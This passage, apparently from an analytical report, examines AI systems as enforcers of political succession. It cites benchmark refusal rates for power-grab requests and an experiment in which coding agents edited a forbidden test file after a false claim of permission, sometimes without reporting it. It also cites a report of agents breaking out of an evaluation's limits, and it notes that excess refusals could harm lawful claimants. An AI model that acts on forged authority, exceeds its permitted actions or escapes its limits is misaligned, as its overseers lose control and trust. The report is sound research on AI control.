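| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce somebody else's power | 14.5% |
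| To take power from somebody else | 23.6% |
| Something that shifts no power (control) | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused requests for power grabs most often and requests for harmless gains least often. Refusals of power grabs rose from 13.8 per cent when one person stood to lose to 41.3 per cent when a whole society did. Refusals of the control requests did not rise in this way, which suggests that models respond to the stakes as well as to an unpleasant tone.

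The models' average refusal rates across all four kinds of request ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 per cent, and models that often refused power requests also tended to refuse the control requests. A ruler or plotter who could choose the enforcers' model could pick one that hardly ever refuses.

The averages would also have different implications for an army of human soldiers than for an army of AI copies. Among 10,000 soldiers who each had a 41 per cent chance of refusing, about 4,100 would refuse. If 10,000 copies of one model processed the same order in the same way, they would all refuse or all obey.

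Refusals also depended on who was asking. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for every kind of power request and rose by about 43 per cent for the controls. Doubling the odds raises a refusal rate of 20 per cent to 33 per cent. These extra refusals could hurt a lawful successor who gave orders through an AI assistant. Models were also somewhat more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. That bias was small, and raw refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points in the comparison between the American and Chinese sides. Individual models refused much more in some languages than in others, so two claimants with equally good evidence might get different answers if they used different languages.

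PowerBench measures shifts of power, whether or not they are legitimate. Under its definitions, the deputy and the chair would both be asking for help with a power grab, and so would a lawful heir who wanted to remove a usurper. A high refusal rate therefore isn't always a good result. Each test was a single message asking for advice, and no model had to weigh two people's evidence or act on its answer. The models' reasoning was switched off, and an automated judge counted even partial help as help.

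### False permission in a coding task

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested how AI agents respond to a false claim of authority. The agents had to repair software, but they could meet one requirement only by editing a test file that their instructions had told them not to edit. In some runs, a lower-ranking message claimed that somebody in charge had authorized the edit. In others, the agents heard that another agent had made the edit and had or had not been punished, or they heard nothing. The table adds up Zhang's results across three combinations of instructions and tools.

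| Model | Forbidden edits with no claim of permission | Forbidden edits after a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0 of 61 runs | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 of 49 | 2 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0 of 40 | 1 of 14 |

All three edits followed a false claim of permission. If the claim had made no difference, all three would follow it by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, although this calculation pools results from different models and from repeated runs of the same seven tasks. Gemini reversed its edit on the next turn. Sol made both of its edits when it had tools that made editing easy. In that set-up, it considered the edit in five of seven runs and declined in three of those five.

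Fable rejected the claim because a message of that rank could not lift the restriction. Under strict instructions, it reported the problem to a human in all 13 runs with the false claim. Under looser instructions, it still made no edit, but it reported nothing in all seven runs. With AI enforcers, this difference in reporting would determine whether anyone learned that a usurper had tried to command them.

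News of what other agents had done led to no edits. This supports the assumption in the replay of August 1991 that enforcers, unlike human soldiers, would not desert because others had. But Zhang cites research on large groups of agents in which rule-breaking spread through shared systems and other agents started reporting it, so enforcers that share data might influence one another. Zhang also cites a finding that agents may later act on false permissions stored in their memory, which would make a forged entry in the ruler's records more dangerous than a forged paper.

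Zhang's test had a right answer because a standing rule outranked the claim. A disputed succession may have no such rule, and the claimants may have equal rank. Zhang also never gave the agents genuine permission, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly. If that model enforced a succession, it would reject the lawful heir too.

### How reliable obedience would have to be

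The replays assume that enforcers obey whoever passes their test and nobody else. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of the limits OpenAI had set for them in a cybersecurity evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR reported.

AI enforcers must be unusually reliable when judging claims to succession, because real transfers of power are rare and false claims could be frequent. Suppose a ruler reigns for 48 years, one impostor a year tries to take command, and the enforcers wrongly accept 1 per cent of impostors. The chance that at least one impostor succeeds is 38 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the enforcers could wrongly accept only about one impostor in 4,800.

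Zhang's experiment is far too small to establish such a rate. Even Fable, which made no errors in 20 runs, could have a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 4,800 would take about 14,400 realistic trials without a mistake, and every new version of the model would need its own trials. The trials would also have to include lawful heirs, because a model could avoid accepting impostors by rejecting every claim.

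### Obey the last ruler, stand down or choose

When AI enforcers cannot tell who rules, they can keep obeying the last valid ruler, obey nobody, or choose a claimant. Each response gives the rivals different incentives.

| Enforcers' response | What it invites rivals to do | The deputy and the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the last valid ruler | Hide a death, imitate the ruler or prolong the dispute | Neither commands, and the dead ruler's orders continue |
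| Stand down | Start a dispute and win it with human gunmen | Whoever holds the palace has the advantage |
| Choose a claimant | Forge evidence, threaten judges or shape the test beforehand | One commands within minutes, perhaps wrongly |

Having AI systems obey the last valid ruler works best while that ruler is alive and in contact with them. Under this rule, the Moscow committee would have gained nothing by announcing that Gorbachev was ill. But an incumbent who had lost a vote could stay in command just by disputing the count, and rivals who could not depose a ruler would have more reason to kill one. After a ruler died, people who benefited from the old orders could keep them in force by blocking agreement on a successor.

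Standing down when rivals claim authority is close to what Anthropic asks of Claude when somebody has compromised its chain of authority. This is usually safe for a chatbot, because people can carry on without it. If the enforcers are the only police, standing down helps whoever is best armed. It also gives people with no serious claim a reason to start a dispute, since a forged will could disable the enforcers for a day.

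If a usurper gains *R* by winning and loses *c* by failing, a false claim is worth making when its chance of success is above *c*/(*R* + *c*). If *R* is ten times *c*, that is about 9 per cent. A usurper with a 30 per cent chance of winning a gunfight would therefore make a false claim if the enforcers stood down, but not if they chose between the claimants and mistakenly accepted only 5 per cent of false claims.

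Command of the world (*R*) may be worth much more than ten times the loss from a failed claim (*c*). If *R* is a hundred times *c*, a 1 per cent chance of success is enough to make a false claim worthwhile, so a test with a 5 per cent error rate no longer deters anyone. Harsher punishment would raise *c*, but it would also deter honest claimants with incomplete evidence. A wrong choice could become permanent, because the winner could order the maintainers to rewrite the test.

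The AI enforcers could make their choice of ruler provisional for a year. During that time, the new ruler could govern but not change the test for judging claims, retrain the enforcers, or harm the losing claimant or the judges. If a usurper had a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, and a court had an 80 per cent chance of exposing the false claim within the year, the usurper's chance of lasting success would fall to 1 per cent. However, the year would also give a defeated rival time to threaten the court into removing a lawful ruler.

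Combining the responses would reduce some of these dangers. Enforcers could obey a living ruler until a term ended or a valid vote removed them. If nobody clearly held the office, a body named in advance could make a provisional choice by a fixed date. Until it chose, the enforcers could protect people and refuse either claimant's orders against the other. If the deputy took command whenever that body missed the deadline, the deputy's supporters would try to prevent a decision. Giving command instead to a caretaker who could never hold the office permanently would remove that incentive from both claimants, but the caretaker would gain from delay. The caretaker's command could also end on a fixed date, but the enforcers would still need to know whom to obey afterward.
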